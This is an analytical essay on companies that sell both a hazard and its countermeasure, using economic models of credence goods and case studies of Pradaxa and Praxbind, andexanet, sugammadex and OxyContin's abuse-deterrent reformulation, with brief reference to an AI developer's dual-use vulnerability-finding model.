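# When the company that makes a hazard also sells the protection against it

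## How a company comes to sell both a danger and the protection from it

Some companies make a dangerous product and also supply the defence against it. The German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim sells Pradaxa, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, and Praxbind, an injection that neutralises Pradaxa in an emergency. The American AI developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained a model able to surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it would supply the model to organisations that defend important software, at first on free credits and later for a fee.

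A hazard is a product or capability that can harm its user or someone else. A countermeasure, or defence, is anything that helps prevent, detect or undo that harm. The maker is the company that produces the hazard and also supplies or funds the countermeasure. Often a third party faces the hazard without making or buying it. The blood thinner Pradaxa and its antidote Praxbind are separate substances, but the same thing can also be a hazard or a countermeasure depending on who uses it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a vulnerability also lets an attacker exploit it.

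A company that sells both a danger and the protection from it can resemble a racketeer, whom the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defined as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". Tilly was writing about governments, which tax their subjects for protection against wars the governments help to cause. A legitimate protector, on this account, has little control over whether the danger appears and charges no more than competitors do. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it includes every company that sells a drug and its antidote. People take a blood thinner because it prevents strokes, unlike a mobster's threat to burn down a shop, which is of no use to the shopkeeper. But Tilly's two criteria, control over the danger and price relative to competitors, are worth applying to any company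 that sells both.

### How a defence earns money

The least obvious reason for a company to sell the protection is that it makes the hazardous product easier to sell. When American regulators approved Praxbind, the antidote to Boehringer Ingelheim's blood thinner Pradaxa, the company said it expected doctors to use the antidote rarely, but that having it available could give them and their patients "added assurance in choosing PRADAXA" (*FDA Approves Praxbind® (idarucizumab), Specific Reversal Agent for Pradaxa®*, 2015). An antidote like that can be profitable even if it earns nothing itself. Suppose keeping hospitals stocked with it costs $20 million a year, and the reassurance brings in 40,000 extra patients, each worth $1,000 a year in profit on the blood thinner. Those patients bring in $40 million a year, so the company gains $20 million even without charging for the antidote.

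The maker can also charge for the defence. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Such income depends on customers continuing to feel threatened, and it can rise with sales of the hazard.

The remaining way is for a regulator or a court to require the protection. If an agency will let a weedkiller stay on the market only with a safety additive in it, the additive is worth as much to the company as the whole weedkiller business, and may be worth more if rivals cannot get it. Economists use the term entry barrier for anything that keeps rivals out of a market, such as a patent or a required ingredient that only one company may sell. A company that owns the patent on the additive can refuse to license it or charge competitors for every litre, so the agency's safety rule also lets the company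 limit who can sell the weedkiller.

One defence can earn money in all of these ways at once, and none of them strictly needs the defence to work. A sham, meaning a countermeasure that looks right but does not work, reassures doctors as well as a real one until somebody finds out. It also satisfies a regulator who checks that the additive is in the bottle but never counts the poisonings.

### What the maker knows, and what tempts it

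The maker of a hazard usually learns of it before anyone else. Boehringer Ingelheim began its antidote research in 2009, the year before Pradaxa went on sale in the United States. Anthropic saw what its model could do to other people's software while the model was still unreleased. An outsider has to wait for the product, buy it, take it apart and see who gets hurt, while the maker already has the formula, the test results, the complaints and the staff who know how the product fails. Only the maker can build the defence into the product or hold the product back until the defence is ready. Judged only on quality and cost, the maker would often be the best choice to produce the countermeasure.

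Knowing a hazard well also gives a company reasons to hide it. In *Commons Ignorance*, a study of American environmental law, Wagner (2004) starts from the premise that companies know most about the harm they do, and argues that they mostly gain nothing by disclosing it. A company that studies its own product pays for the research, and if the research finds harm, it also faces fines and tighter restrictions. So it is better off not looking, or keeping quiet if it has looked. When outsiders publish something damaging, it has reason to spend money on discrediting them. Wagner argues that the law mostly leaves these incentives alone and sometimes strengthens them, though it does make manufacturers of certain products, such as pesticides, run prescribed toxicity tests to get or keep a place on the market.

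Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* reviews cases in which companies neglected early signs of danger, from asbestos to growth hormones in meat. In virtually all of them, carrying on looked profitable. With leaded petrol, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded and ran all the relevant health studies for more than forty years, and General Motors controlled which findings were released. Such cases show how far a company can go when it is the only one doing the research, but they come from a collection about unheeded warnings, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies heed them.

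Wagner's polluter wants silence, but a company that also sells a countermeasure can gain when people hear about the hazard. Le Menestrel and Rode found a few industries that pressed for early warnings instead of burying them, such as the oyster growers of Arcachon in France, who backed restrictions on a toxic boat paint, and the beekeepers who campaigned over the insecticide Gaucho. Those groups were victims whose income depended on ending the hazard, while the maker's income depends on the hazard continuing under some degree of control. The maker wants the public worried enough to buy the protection, but not so worried that regulators ban the product.

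### When the real thing pays

A small piece of arithmetic shows when these pressures add up to an honest product. Suppose a maker has decided to offer a defence and must choose between one that works and a sham. Five quantities matter:

- G is the extra profit that the maker earns only if the defence truly works.
- π is the chance that somebody exposes a sham.
- L is what the maker loses if that happens.
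- K is the extra cost of making the real thing.
- R is the profit on defence sales that the maker loses when the hazard shrinks.

Call the maker's profit from an unexposed sham B. Allowing for the risk of exposure, the sham brings in B − πL on average. The real defence brings in B + G − K − R. The real one is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, and B then drops out:

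G + πL > K + R

If buyers can judge what they are getting, a working defence might earn the maker an extra $10 million from them (G) and cost an extra $6 million to make (K). With the other terms at zero, the company makes the working defence and is $4 million better off, with no regulator or court involved.

Now suppose buyers can't tell the two versions apart. They pay the same for either, so G is zero, while K is still $6 million. The expected penalty, πL, must therefore exceed $6 million on its own. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the loss on exposure must be above $60 million. At 1% it must be above $600 million, which is more than many companies could pay. At 30%, $20 million is enough. An independent test, meaning a check by people the maker doesn't control and can't silence, raises the chance of exposure and so has the same effect as a much bigger fine. Tripling that chance is as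 good as tripling the penalty, and it may cost much less to arrange.

Bystanders are a harder case, even when the defence is cheap. A company might sell a chemical that seeps into the neighbours' wells, and also sell the neighbours kits for treating the water. A treatment that cleared the wells for good would cost only $1 million more than a useless one (K), but it would also end $2 million of future kit sales (R). The farmers who buy the chemical do not drink from those wells and will not pay extra for clean ones, and the neighbours cannot measure what is in the water, so G is again zero. For the company to profit more from the effective treatment, the expected penalty for selling the useless one must exceed $3 million, two thirds of which is the lost kit sales. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty on exposure must exceed $30 million.

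*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) explains why people would pay a company not to sell a product they fear. Its leading example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but were afraid of who else might get them, and both paid Ukraine heavily as it gave up its arsenal. In 1994 alone, American aid included $350 million towards dismantling. Suppose one customer would pay $10 million for a product, and the sale would cost each of two neighbours $8 million. By threatening to go ahead, the seller can collect up to $8 million from each neighbour, $16 million in all, for not selling, provided it would really carry out the threat and the neighbours cannot move out of range.

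G is easy to overestimate because it includes only profit that a sham would not have earned. Profit from reassuring doctors counts only if they can tell a working antidote from a useless one, and profit from being allowed to stay on the market counts only if the regulator tests whether the defence works. If the regulator does test, and will withdraw a product that earns $50 million a year when its defence fails, then G is $50 million a year and hardly any plausible K will outweigh it. The same rule can therefore make a company care a great deal whether its defence works or leave it indifferent, depending on what the regulator measures.

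### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Protective products usually fall into the middle case above, where buyers cannot judge quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence qualities" for those that buyers cannot easily judge even after buying and using a product. Phillip Nelson had earlier separated qualities that shoppers can check before buying from those they discover only through use. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives a restaurant meal as an example of all three. The diner can read the price beforehand and knows the taste afterwards, but never finds out whether the vegetables were organic.

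The term "credence good" now covers two different situations, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). In one, customers do not know what they need but can see whether the problem went away, as with a car repair. In the other, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with dolphin-friendly tuna. A countermeasure against a rare event can have both problems. A firm that buys security software and suffers no break-in does not know whether the software stopped an attacker or no attacker came, and it probably did not know how much protection it needed. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) argues that AI output is also largely a credence good, because buyers often cannot tell subtly wrong code from correct code. A customer who pays an AI model to repair software may therefore be unable to tell whether the repair is correct.

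Sellers do take advantage of customers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the main survey of the field, cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative was. The survey divides cheating into undertreatment (the customer needs the elaborate version and gets the simple one), overtreatment (the reverse) and overcharging for work the seller never did. Selling a sham defence is undertreatment. Frightening people into buying protection they do not need is overtreatment, and the maker of a hazard is well placed to do it because it both describes the danger and sells the protection. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that whoever prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. Dulleck and colleagues cite evidence that in Japan, where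 doctors often both prescribed and sold drugs, prescriptions followed the markup on the drug.

In the underlying model, a buyer needs high quality with probability h and low quality otherwise. Sufficient quality is worth v to the buyer, and anything less is worth nothing. High quality costs the seller more. An unconstrained seller profits most by always supplying the cheap version and charging the high price, so a sensible buyer expects a benefit of only (1 − h)v. If half of all buyers need high quality and a solved problem is worth $100, nobody should pay more than $50, so honest jobs disappear from the market if they cost the seller $60.

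Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that, in theory, either verifiability or liability fixes this, provided that customers are all alike and that going to a second expert after the diagnosis would be wasteful. Verifiability means that the buyer can see which version the seller supplied. The seller can then set prices that give the same profit on both versions and has no reason to lie. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which the model treats as a flat rule that the seller must supply something sufficient.

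Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter then tested the theory with 936 participants playing buyers and sellers. They tested every combination of four conditions, each present or absent: liability, verifiability, the buyer's ability to recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and competition between sellers. Liability made a large difference, while verifiability and recognising the seller made little. Competition lowered prices and led more people to trade, but without liability sellers still frequently supplied too little. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran a similar market with language models in both roles, and under verifiability alone no artificial customer approached a seller. This result is weaker evidence about people, but it is consistent with the human experiment.

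This means L deserves more trust than G in the inequality. But liability in the laboratory was absolute, because the software did not let a seller undertreat anyone. Courts are slow and victims have to prove what happened, so in practice L must be multiplied by π. Liability also does not prevent overselling. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models two competing repairers who must fix the fault or go unpaid, with customers who can seek a second opinion at a cost. It finds no equilibrium without fraud: the repairs always work, but the repairers prescribe more than the job needs.

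### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality includes reputation only as a lump sum within L, although companies sell year after year. Suppose exposure would cost the maker in the second example $15 million of profit a year. With five years left on its patent, it has $75 million to lose, more than the $60 million threshold. With two years left, it has $30 million to lose, so the sham is profitable. The company may therefore have good reason to be honest early in the patent's life and less reason later.

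Reputation may not help much in practice where buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Buyers in the 936-person experiment could remember only their own dealings with a seller, so public reputation might work better than the result suggests. But the public has little information to judge by. Lantzy and colleagues compared 158 online reviews and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists and house cleaners, whose work customers can see. Le Menestrel and Rode add that when the public does not know about the early warnings or underestimates the risk, it usually has little or no concern, so reputation gives a company too little reason to take precautions.

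Professional norms also affect the company's choice, though they don't appear in its accounts. Dulleck and Kerschbamer treat the Hippocratic Oath as a working safeguard against undertreatment, and an engineer may be too ashamed to sign off a useless safety device. Norms can also encourage overtreatment, as in an experiment cited by Chiu and Karni in which car mechanics were more likely than students to provide unnecessary work.

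Staff who object can refuse to build the sham, or they can raise π by telling someone. The maker can then lower π again, which the inequality leaves out because it treats π as a fixed number. Wagner lists nondisclosure contracts, trade-secret protection and litigation settlements among the legal means of keeping damaging information private. General Motors did not need even those while it controlled the research on lead.

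### Five questions to ask of any maker

People outside a company usually can't determine G or K, but they can often learn enough to guess which side of the inequality is larger. Five questions cover most of what they need to know.

1. Is the protected person the buyer? If the people at risk choose and pay for the defence, one that works may win their custom, and G can be more than zero. If they are neighbours or bystanders it usually is not. Some makers protect people who pay nothing: Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, offers free security scans to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. The motive for doing that well has to come from somewhere other than the sale.

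2. Can outsiders test the defence? This sets π, and it can raise G as well, since a trustworthy test result lets buyers tell a real defence from a sham. Access matters as much as skill. A laboratory that needs the maker's permission to publish is not independent.

3. Does failure cost the maker? The cost may be damages, a lost licence or customers who leave. What matters is whether it falls on the company that chose the sham, and whether it is large enough once multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

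4. Can others supply the defence? Rivals hold the price down, and they have a motive to expose a maker's sham. Where an entry barrier keeps them out, the public has only the maker's version and often only the maker's word for it. Competition alone is not a cure, as the experiment showed, because rival sellers undertreated their customers too when nothing made them liable.

5. Do defence sales grow with the danger? This is R. It is close to zero for an antidote that the company expects doctors to use rarely and sells mainly as reassurance. For a defence that customers must buy again every year for as long as the threat lasts, it can be the largest number in the inequality.

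## Blood thinners and their reversal drugs

An anticoagulant, or blood thinner, slows the chain of reactions by which blood clots. Near the end of that chain, an enzyme called factor Xa helps produce another enzyme, thrombin, which builds the fibrin mesh that holds a clot together. Many people take an anticoagulant because they have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart, where it can form a clot that travels to the brain and causes a stroke. The body uses the same reactions to seal torn blood vessels, so a patient on an anticoagulant who starts to bleed, for example from the stomach or inside the skull, bleeds for longer. Among people taking the modern anticoagulant tablets, 2% to 4% a year have a major bleed, according to a 2024 briefing document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

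For more than fifty years, warfarin was the usual blood-thinning tablet. Doctors have to test warfarin patients' blood regularly and adjust the dose. Boehringer Ingelheim's dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, blocks thrombin directly, and the company offered it in fixed doses with no routine blood tests. Boehringer called this the drug's unique selling point, according to the medical journal The BMJ (2014).

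### Five years without an antidote

The FDA approved Pradaxa for atrial fibrillation in October 2010 based on one large trial, RE-LY, although it normally asks for at least two. Patients on the higher dose had fewer strokes than patients on warfarin and about as many major bleeds. The patients who then took the drug were older. In *Dabigatran*, an investigation for The BMJ, Cohen (2014) found company marketing data in which 30% of Pradaxa patients were 80 or older, compared with 17% over 80 in RE-LY. Older people bleed more easily, and Boehringer's safety information still stated in May 2014 that no drug specifically reversed Pradaxa's effect. Dialysis could remove the drug from the blood, but doctors had little experience using it on bleeding patients.

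In 2011 the FDA received reports of 542 deaths among patients taking dabigatran (Pradaxa) and 72 among patients taking warfarin. Those figures are a poor guide to how dangerous dabigatran was, because doctors report problems with a new drug more readily than with one they have used for decades. The FDA later compared more than 134,000 older Americans who were starting either drug. Those taking dabigatran had fewer clot-related strokes, brain bleeds and deaths, but more major bleeding from the gut.

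By then thousands of people had sued Boehringer, accusing it of giving too little warning about the risks (Reuters, *Boehringer to Settle Lawsuits against Blockbuster Drug Pradaxa for $650 Million*). When it announced the $650 million settlement, Boehringer Ingelheim (2014) put the number of claims at about 4,000, which works out at roughly $160,000 each, and maintained that they lacked merit. Pradaxa's sales had passed $1 billion a year by April 2012, so the settlement cost at most about eight months of sales, a real penalty but one a company could survive several times.

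Boehringer was also losing customers because its blood thinner had no antidote. In April 2014 the FDA co-sponsored a meeting of drug companies, regulators and doctors on reversal drugs. Levy and Shaw (2026), in *Targeted anticoagulant reversal, unintended consequences*, recall that participants thought doctors prescribed anticoagulants too rarely for atrial fibrillation, often because there was no reliable way to reverse them. An antidote would therefore help sell the blood thinner, one of the routes to profit described in the first section. The participants also agreed that regulators could reasonably approve a reversal drug on laboratory measurements and early safety data, because large trials of patient outcomes seemed impractical. American and European regulators approved Boehringer's antidote, idarucizumab (Praxbind), in 2015.

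### How idarucizumab works and what its study measured

Dabigatran binds to thrombin and stops it from making fibrin. Idarucizumab is a fragment of an antibody, a protein that binds to one particular target. *An Update on the Reversal of Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants* explains that the fragment's structure resembles thrombin's, so dabigatran binds to it too. The fragment binds the drug about 350 times as strongly as thrombin does, according to *Reversal Agents*. It takes up both loose dabigatran in the blood and dabigatran already attached to thrombin, and it almost never releases the drug. Within minutes of the injection, it has bound all the dabigatran in the blood plasma, which frees the thrombin to work again. The kidneys later clear the fragment with the drug still attached.

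Boehringer funded the main study of the antidote, RE-VERSE AD, whose full results appeared in *Idarucizumab for Dabigatran Reversal* (2017). Doctors gave the same 5-gram dose to 503 patients on dabigatran, 301 with uncontrolled bleeding and 202 who needed surgery or another urgent procedure. The study had no control group. The main measure was how much of dabigatran's effect on clotting time, tested in blood samples, was reversed within four hours, and the median was 100%. Doctors judged clotting normal during the procedure in 93.4% of the patients who needed one. Among the bleeding patients whom doctors could assess, bleeding stopped after a median of 2.5 hours. Nearly 19% of each group died within 90 days, and 6.3% of the bleeding patients and 7.4% of the others had a harmful clot.

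This is strong evidence that idarucizumab removes dabigatran's effect, even without a control group. The body takes many hours to clear dabigatran, so nothing else could plausibly have returned hundreds of patients' clotting times to normal so quickly. But the study can't show that the patients bled less or lived longer than they would have without the injection, because some bleeding stops by itself and some patients die of the illness that brought them to hospital. It also can't show whether the antidote caused any of the clots, since the patients were prone to clots and had just lost the drug that protected them.

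The final 2.5-hour figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes patients bleeding inside the skull, who made up about a third of the bleeding group. Core EM, a teaching site for emergency doctors, points out that an earlier analysis of 90 patients, which included such patients, gave a median of 11.4 hours.

Boehringer argued that withholding the antidote from a control group would have been unethical. That argument relies on the antidote helping patients, which was the open question, and a later trial of a different reversal drug did recruit a control group of people with brain bleeds. Retrospective comparisons have not settled the question. *Evaluation of Direct Oral Anticoagulant Reversal Agents in Intracranial Hemorrhage* summarises a study of 112 patients with dabigatran-related brain bleeds, in which 11.6% of those who got idarucizumab died, compared with 2.8% of those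 who did not get it. Doctors may well have kept the antidote for the worst cases, so the difference is weak evidence about the drug's effect.

*Reversal of oral anticoagulation in patients with acute intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 92% of the patients in RE-VERSE AD had abnormal clotting times on arrival. So about one in twelve got the antidote with no measurable dabigatran effect to reverse. Their doctors could have found this out with a quick bedside test.

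### The dispute over monitoring

In June 2010 a Boehringer employee reminded colleagues by email that the company had decided two years earlier not to develop a bedside device for such a test, because the device would go against the claim that dabigatran needed no monitoring. The email became public during the American lawsuits, along with the other internal documents that Cohen used.

The case for monitoring starts from how much dabigatran levels differ between patients. The RE-LY investigators had measured these levels in patients' blood, and by August 2011 Boehringer staff had drafted a paper on the results. Concentrations varied about fivefold among patients on the same dose. Above a certain level, major bleeding kept rising while the stroke rate hardly changed. The staff suggested that there was a best range, and that measuring patients' levels and adjusting the dose could improve the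 balance of benefit and risk. In June 2012 company staff circulated a simulation of a simple version, in which doctors would measure each patient's level once, perhaps repeat the test yearly, and adjust the dose. They estimated that this could reduce major bleeding by perhaps 30% to 40% compared with well-controlled warfarin, without losing protection against stroke.

In RE-LY, dabigatran at a fixed dose caused about as many major bleeds as warfarin. If 3% of 100,000 patients have a major bleed each year, that is 3,000 people. A 30% reduction would spare about 900 of them, if the simulation was right. An antidote treats bleeds only after they have begun, and almost a fifth of the bleeding patients who received it in RE-VERSE AD died within three months.

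Boehringer showed the simulation to neither doctors nor regulators. It had also kept the 2011 draft out of view in March 2012, when the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, asked a group of experts whether patients on dabigatran needed their levels checked. Boehringer's presentation put the variation between patients at about 2.3-fold and left out the draft's suggestion that adjusting the dose could help. Most of the experts voted against routine monitoring, partly because "the desired plasma drug level and the therapeutic window are not known", although Boehringer's staff had proposed a therapeutic window more than six months earlier. The experts also set aside the Hemoclot test, a laboratory measure of the drug's effect, as still under development. Company employees published a paper that same month reporting that the test was accurate.

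In one of the emails, an employee wrote that regular monitoring would mean "a more complex message" and "a weaker value proposition". In February 2013 another asked colleagues to reconsider publishing the draft, saying that it would make the no-monitoring position extremely difficult to defend to health authorities and would hurt Pradaxa against its rivals. The version published that September concluded that a fixed dose, chosen with the patient's characteristics in mind, suited the large majority of patients.

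Boehringer denied withholding any data and called the article "biased" and "misleading", according to MDedge, a medical news site. The company told Cohen that regulators already had all the trial data, that the simulation did not reliably predict patient outcomes, and that the FDA agreed the research did not support setting doses by blood level. It added that the public emails had been selected to make it look bad.

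This reply is partly right. The simulation did not draw on any trial in which doctors had adjusted dabigatran doses by blood level, and the estimated benefit could have been wrong. But regulators can judge a doubtful analysis, and the European agency had raised this question. Boehringer's staff also took adjusting doses by blood level seriously enough to consider relaunching Pradaxa around it. By mid-2012 two rival tablets that also needed no monitoring, rivaroxaban and apixaban, were on sale, so this no longer set Pradaxa apart. A June 2012 strategy document raised the possibility that individual dosing might do so instead. The company considered the regulatory and other obstacles and did not go ahead.

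Boehringer spent years developing an antidote to Pradaxa but kept its analysis of blood monitoring, another way to protect patients, to itself. The antidote did not weaken the sales pitch, and it gave nervous doctors a reason to prescribe the drug. Monitoring would have removed Pradaxa's main convenience over warfarin for every patient, including the great majority who never have a major bleed. Outside researchers who might have done the analysis lacked the data. In 2011, Paul Chin, a clinical pharmacologist in New Zealand, asked Boehringer for the blood measurements from the RE-LY trial and was told they were confidential.

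### Andexanet, an antidote from another company

Rivaroxaban (Xarelto), sold by Bayer and Johnson & Johnson, and apixaban (Eliquis), sold by Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb, block factor Xa instead of thrombin, so idarucizumab does not reverse their effects. Their reversal drug, andexanet alfa, came from Portola Pharmaceuticals, a much smaller American company. Levy and Shaw write that Portola first intended it for betrixaban, a factor Xa blocker it was developing, and turned to its rivals' drugs because doctors had adopted them so quickly. The drug, branded Andexxa, later passed to AstraZeneca.

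Andexanet is an altered form of human factor Xa that can't take part in clotting. It acts as a decoy, binding the drugs that block factor Xa so that the patient's own enzyme is free to work. Because it closely resembles factor Xa, it also binds tissue factor pathway inhibitor, a natural protein that restrains clotting. According to the FDA briefing document, andexanet's effect on the blood thinner is gone about two hours after the infusion ends, while the inhibitor takes about four days to return to its earlier level. It is unclear how much each effect contributes to stopping bleeds and to causing unwanted clots.

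The FDA approved andexanet in 2018 based on blood measurements in healthy volunteers, the kind of evidence the 2014 meeting had endorsed, with supporting results from 35 bleeding patients. As a condition of approval, it required the company to run a randomised trial to find out whether patients benefited. That trial, ANNEXA-I (Connolly et al., 2024), assigned 530 patients who had bleeding inside the skull while taking a factor Xa blocker to andexanet or usual care. Most of the usual-care group received prothrombin complex concentrate, an older mixture of clotting factors that does not remove the blood thinner.

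| Result in ANNEXA-I | Andexanet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding under control at 12 hours | 67.0% | 53.1% |
| Harmful clot within 30 days | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Death within 30 days | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| Functionally independent at 30 days | 28.0% | 31.0% |

For every 100 patients who got andexanet instead of usual care, about 14 more had their bleeding under control and about 5 more had a clot. The small differences in death and independence could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to settle whether andexanet affects either. Still, if controlling the bleeding had helped patients much, some sign of it should have appeared in those two outcomes.

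The FDA had anticipated this problem in October 2020, when it told the company that 12 hours was too early to judge success and recommended measuring disability at 90 days. The company did not adopt the suggestion. The FDA's clot rates were also higher than the published ones, at 14.6% with andexanet and 6.9% with usual care. Its analysis excluded patients on blood thinners that andexanet's label did not cover and included strokes that showed up only on scans. About half the patients who had a clot after andexanet had it within three days, when it is usually too dangerous to restart a blood thinner.

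In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers agreed that the drug appeared to control bleeding at 12 hours but that the data did not clearly show a meaningful benefit to patients, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 77th Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen urged the agency to refuse full approval and require a better trial. The price also weakened the case for the drug, since a full dose cost about $50,000, roughly ten times as much as the older concentrate, according to *Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence*.

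AstraZeneca stopped selling andexanet in the United States on December 22, 2025, citing commercial reasons. But the FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa by AstraZeneca* (2025) said the agency considered the drug's risks to outweigh its benefits. *Acute coronary syndrome during active infusion of andexanet alfa* notes that hospitals in some other countries can still buy it.

### Why the maker's own antidote fared better

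Another company that made both a drug and its reversal agent was the Dutch firm Organon. It sold rocuronium, which anaesthetists use to paralyse a patient's muscles during surgery. Its chemists also invented sugammadex, a ring-shaped sugar molecule that encloses rocuronium and ends the paralysis within minutes. Anaesthetists can check that it has worked by stimulating a nerve at the wrist and watching whether the thumb twitches, so they would quickly notice if the drug were ineffective. Rare side effects are harder to detect, and the FDA rejected sugammadex in 2008 over concerns about allergic reactions. It approved the drug in 2015, after Organon's business had passed to Merck. Organon had a commercial reason to want sugammadex to work, since it reverses rocuronium and a close relative but not the competing family of muscle relaxants.

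Boehringer had a similar reason to want a good antidote. A good antidote reassured doctors and helped Pradaxa's sales a little, whereas one that caused strokes would have alarmed them. Portola had no such stake in Eliquis or Xarelto, so it had to earn its return from selling the antidote itself, which may help explain the price.

The difference probably has more to do with chemistry than motive. Dabigatran is a small synthetic molecule, and Boehringer could design a protein that binds to it and little else. Portola wanted a single product that would work against several companies' drugs, so the natural approach was to copy the protein that all those drugs target. The copy still bound to some of the other molecules that the original binds to. An outside company may often face this choice, because an antidote to one rival's drug has a smaller market than an antidote to the whole class.

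The comparison is also uneven because andexanet has been tested against other treatment in a randomised trial and idarucizumab has not. Like idarucizumab, andexanet looked good on blood measurements. In ANNEXA-I it cut the activity of the blood thinners by a median of 94.5%, and in an earlier study without a control group doctors judged that it had controlled the bleeding in almost 80% of patients. The added clots became clear only when the company had to compare it with other treatment. Idarucizumab's targeted action makes a similar hidden harm less likely, and Levy and Shaw still list it as the approved option for dabigatran, but no one has measured whether it saves lives.

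That test came from the FDA, which made the trial a condition of approval, and not from Portola's independence from the makers of Eliquis and Xarelto. Even so, the FDA could not get the company to measure disability at 90 days. Regulators had less power over dabigatran monitoring. A company must hand over its trial data, but Cohen found no legal duty for Boehringer to share the conclusions its own staff had drawn from those data.

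## OxyContin's abuse-resistant pill and treatments for addiction

Purdue Pharma, the American company that made the painkiller OxyContin, built protection against abuse into the pill itself, whereas Boehringer sold its antidote separately. OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid like morphine and heroin. Opioids relieve pain, but they can be addictive, and a large enough dose stops a person breathing.

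Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet released oxycodone slowly over twelve hours and held up to 160 milligrams, or 80 after Purdue withdrew the strongest version in 2001. The older painkiller Percocet held at most 10. Anyone who crushed or dissolved an OxyContin tablet got the full twelve-hour dose at once. FDA officials had expected the slow release to make the drug less attractive to misusers, and the original label stated that it had a lower potential for abuse. Purdue made that claim central to its marketing. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction, in a settlement of about $600 million. By 2010 OxyContin was bringing in more than $3 billion a year.

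The FDA approved a new version of OxyContin in April 2010. The tablet is harder to crush, and in water it turns into a thick gel that is difficult to inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August 2010, without public notice, and began shipping only the new ones four days later. The new design did not prevent people from swallowing too many tablets.

Patients who took OxyContin as prescribed had little reason to pay more for the new version, because it relieved pain only as well as the old one did. Many of the people it was meant to protect were not Purdue's customers, because they took pills prescribed to someone else. To profit from the change, Purdue could not rely on buyers paying more for the protection and needed another source of money.

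### The patent and the generic copies

American law lets a company sell a generic copy of an approved drug without repeating the original clinical trials, unless the FDA finds that the drug's maker withdrew it for safety or effectiveness reasons. Several parties therefore petitioned the FDA to find that Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for some other reason.

Purdue Pharma (2012) told the FDA that the original OxyContin "was safe and effective when taken as directed", but that the company had withdrawn it for safety reasons, so no generic could rely on its approval. The two statements are compatible, because crushing a tablet is not taking it as directed. However, Purdue had sold the original tablet for fourteen years before taking this position.

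The FDA agreed with Purdue on 16 April 2013, the day one of the original pill's patents was due to expire, as the lawyer Kurt Karst pointed out in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms* (2013). On the same day, the agency let Purdue describe the new tablet's abuse-deterrent properties on its label, the first time it had allowed this for any opioid. The agency reasoned in its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) that both versions had the same benefits but the original carried a greater risk of abuse, so the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

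This was a valuable entry barrier of the kind described in the first section. If generic copies of the old tablet had taken only a fifth of OxyContin's sales, Purdue would have lost about $600 million a year, as much as its entire 2007 settlement. A tablet that failed the FDA's tests would not have earned that protection. In the first section's inequality, G was large, and Purdue had a strong incentive to make a tablet that resisted crushing.

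The timing doesn't prove that safety was a pretext. Prescription opioids were involved in 16,651 American overdose deaths in 2010, and people did crush OxyContin. The FDA also didn't grant such requests automatically. It refused Endo the same ruling, although Endo had also replaced its opioid Opana ER with a new version, according to the FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013). *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes a difference that the FDA did not cite: Endo already had generic competitors, so a ruling in its favour would have forced products off the market, while the ruling for Purdue only had to keep generics from entering it.

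The FDA's evidence was mostly about the tablet. Laboratory tests showed that the new version resisted crushing and dissolving, and recreational users with experience of snorting opioids liked it less than the old one when both were crushed. The agency was more cautious about use outside the laboratory, writing that the studies "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in snorting, injecting and other non-oral abuse. In its published reasons, it compared the two tablets but did not discuss whether people who could no longer crush OxyContin might take something else.

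### Misuse fell, then levelled off

*Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015) is the best-known survey of how people who misused OxyContin responded to the abuse-resistant pill. It used anonymous questionnaires from 10,784 people entering treatment for opioid addiction at more than 150 programmes in 48 states between January 2009 and June 2014. In the first half of 2009, 45.1% had misused OxyContin in the previous month. That share fell to 26.0% by the second half of 2012 and then levelled off, at 26.7% in the first half of 2014.

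The researchers also questioned 244 of these patients in more detail, and 153 of them had misused the original tablet. Of those 153, 51 kept misusing OxyContin after the new version came out, 51 replaced it with other drugs, and 46 had never used it enough for the change to matter. Only 5 gave up drugs altogether. Of the 37 who gave a usable answer about what they had switched to, 26 had switched to heroin, most often because it was cheaper and easier to get.

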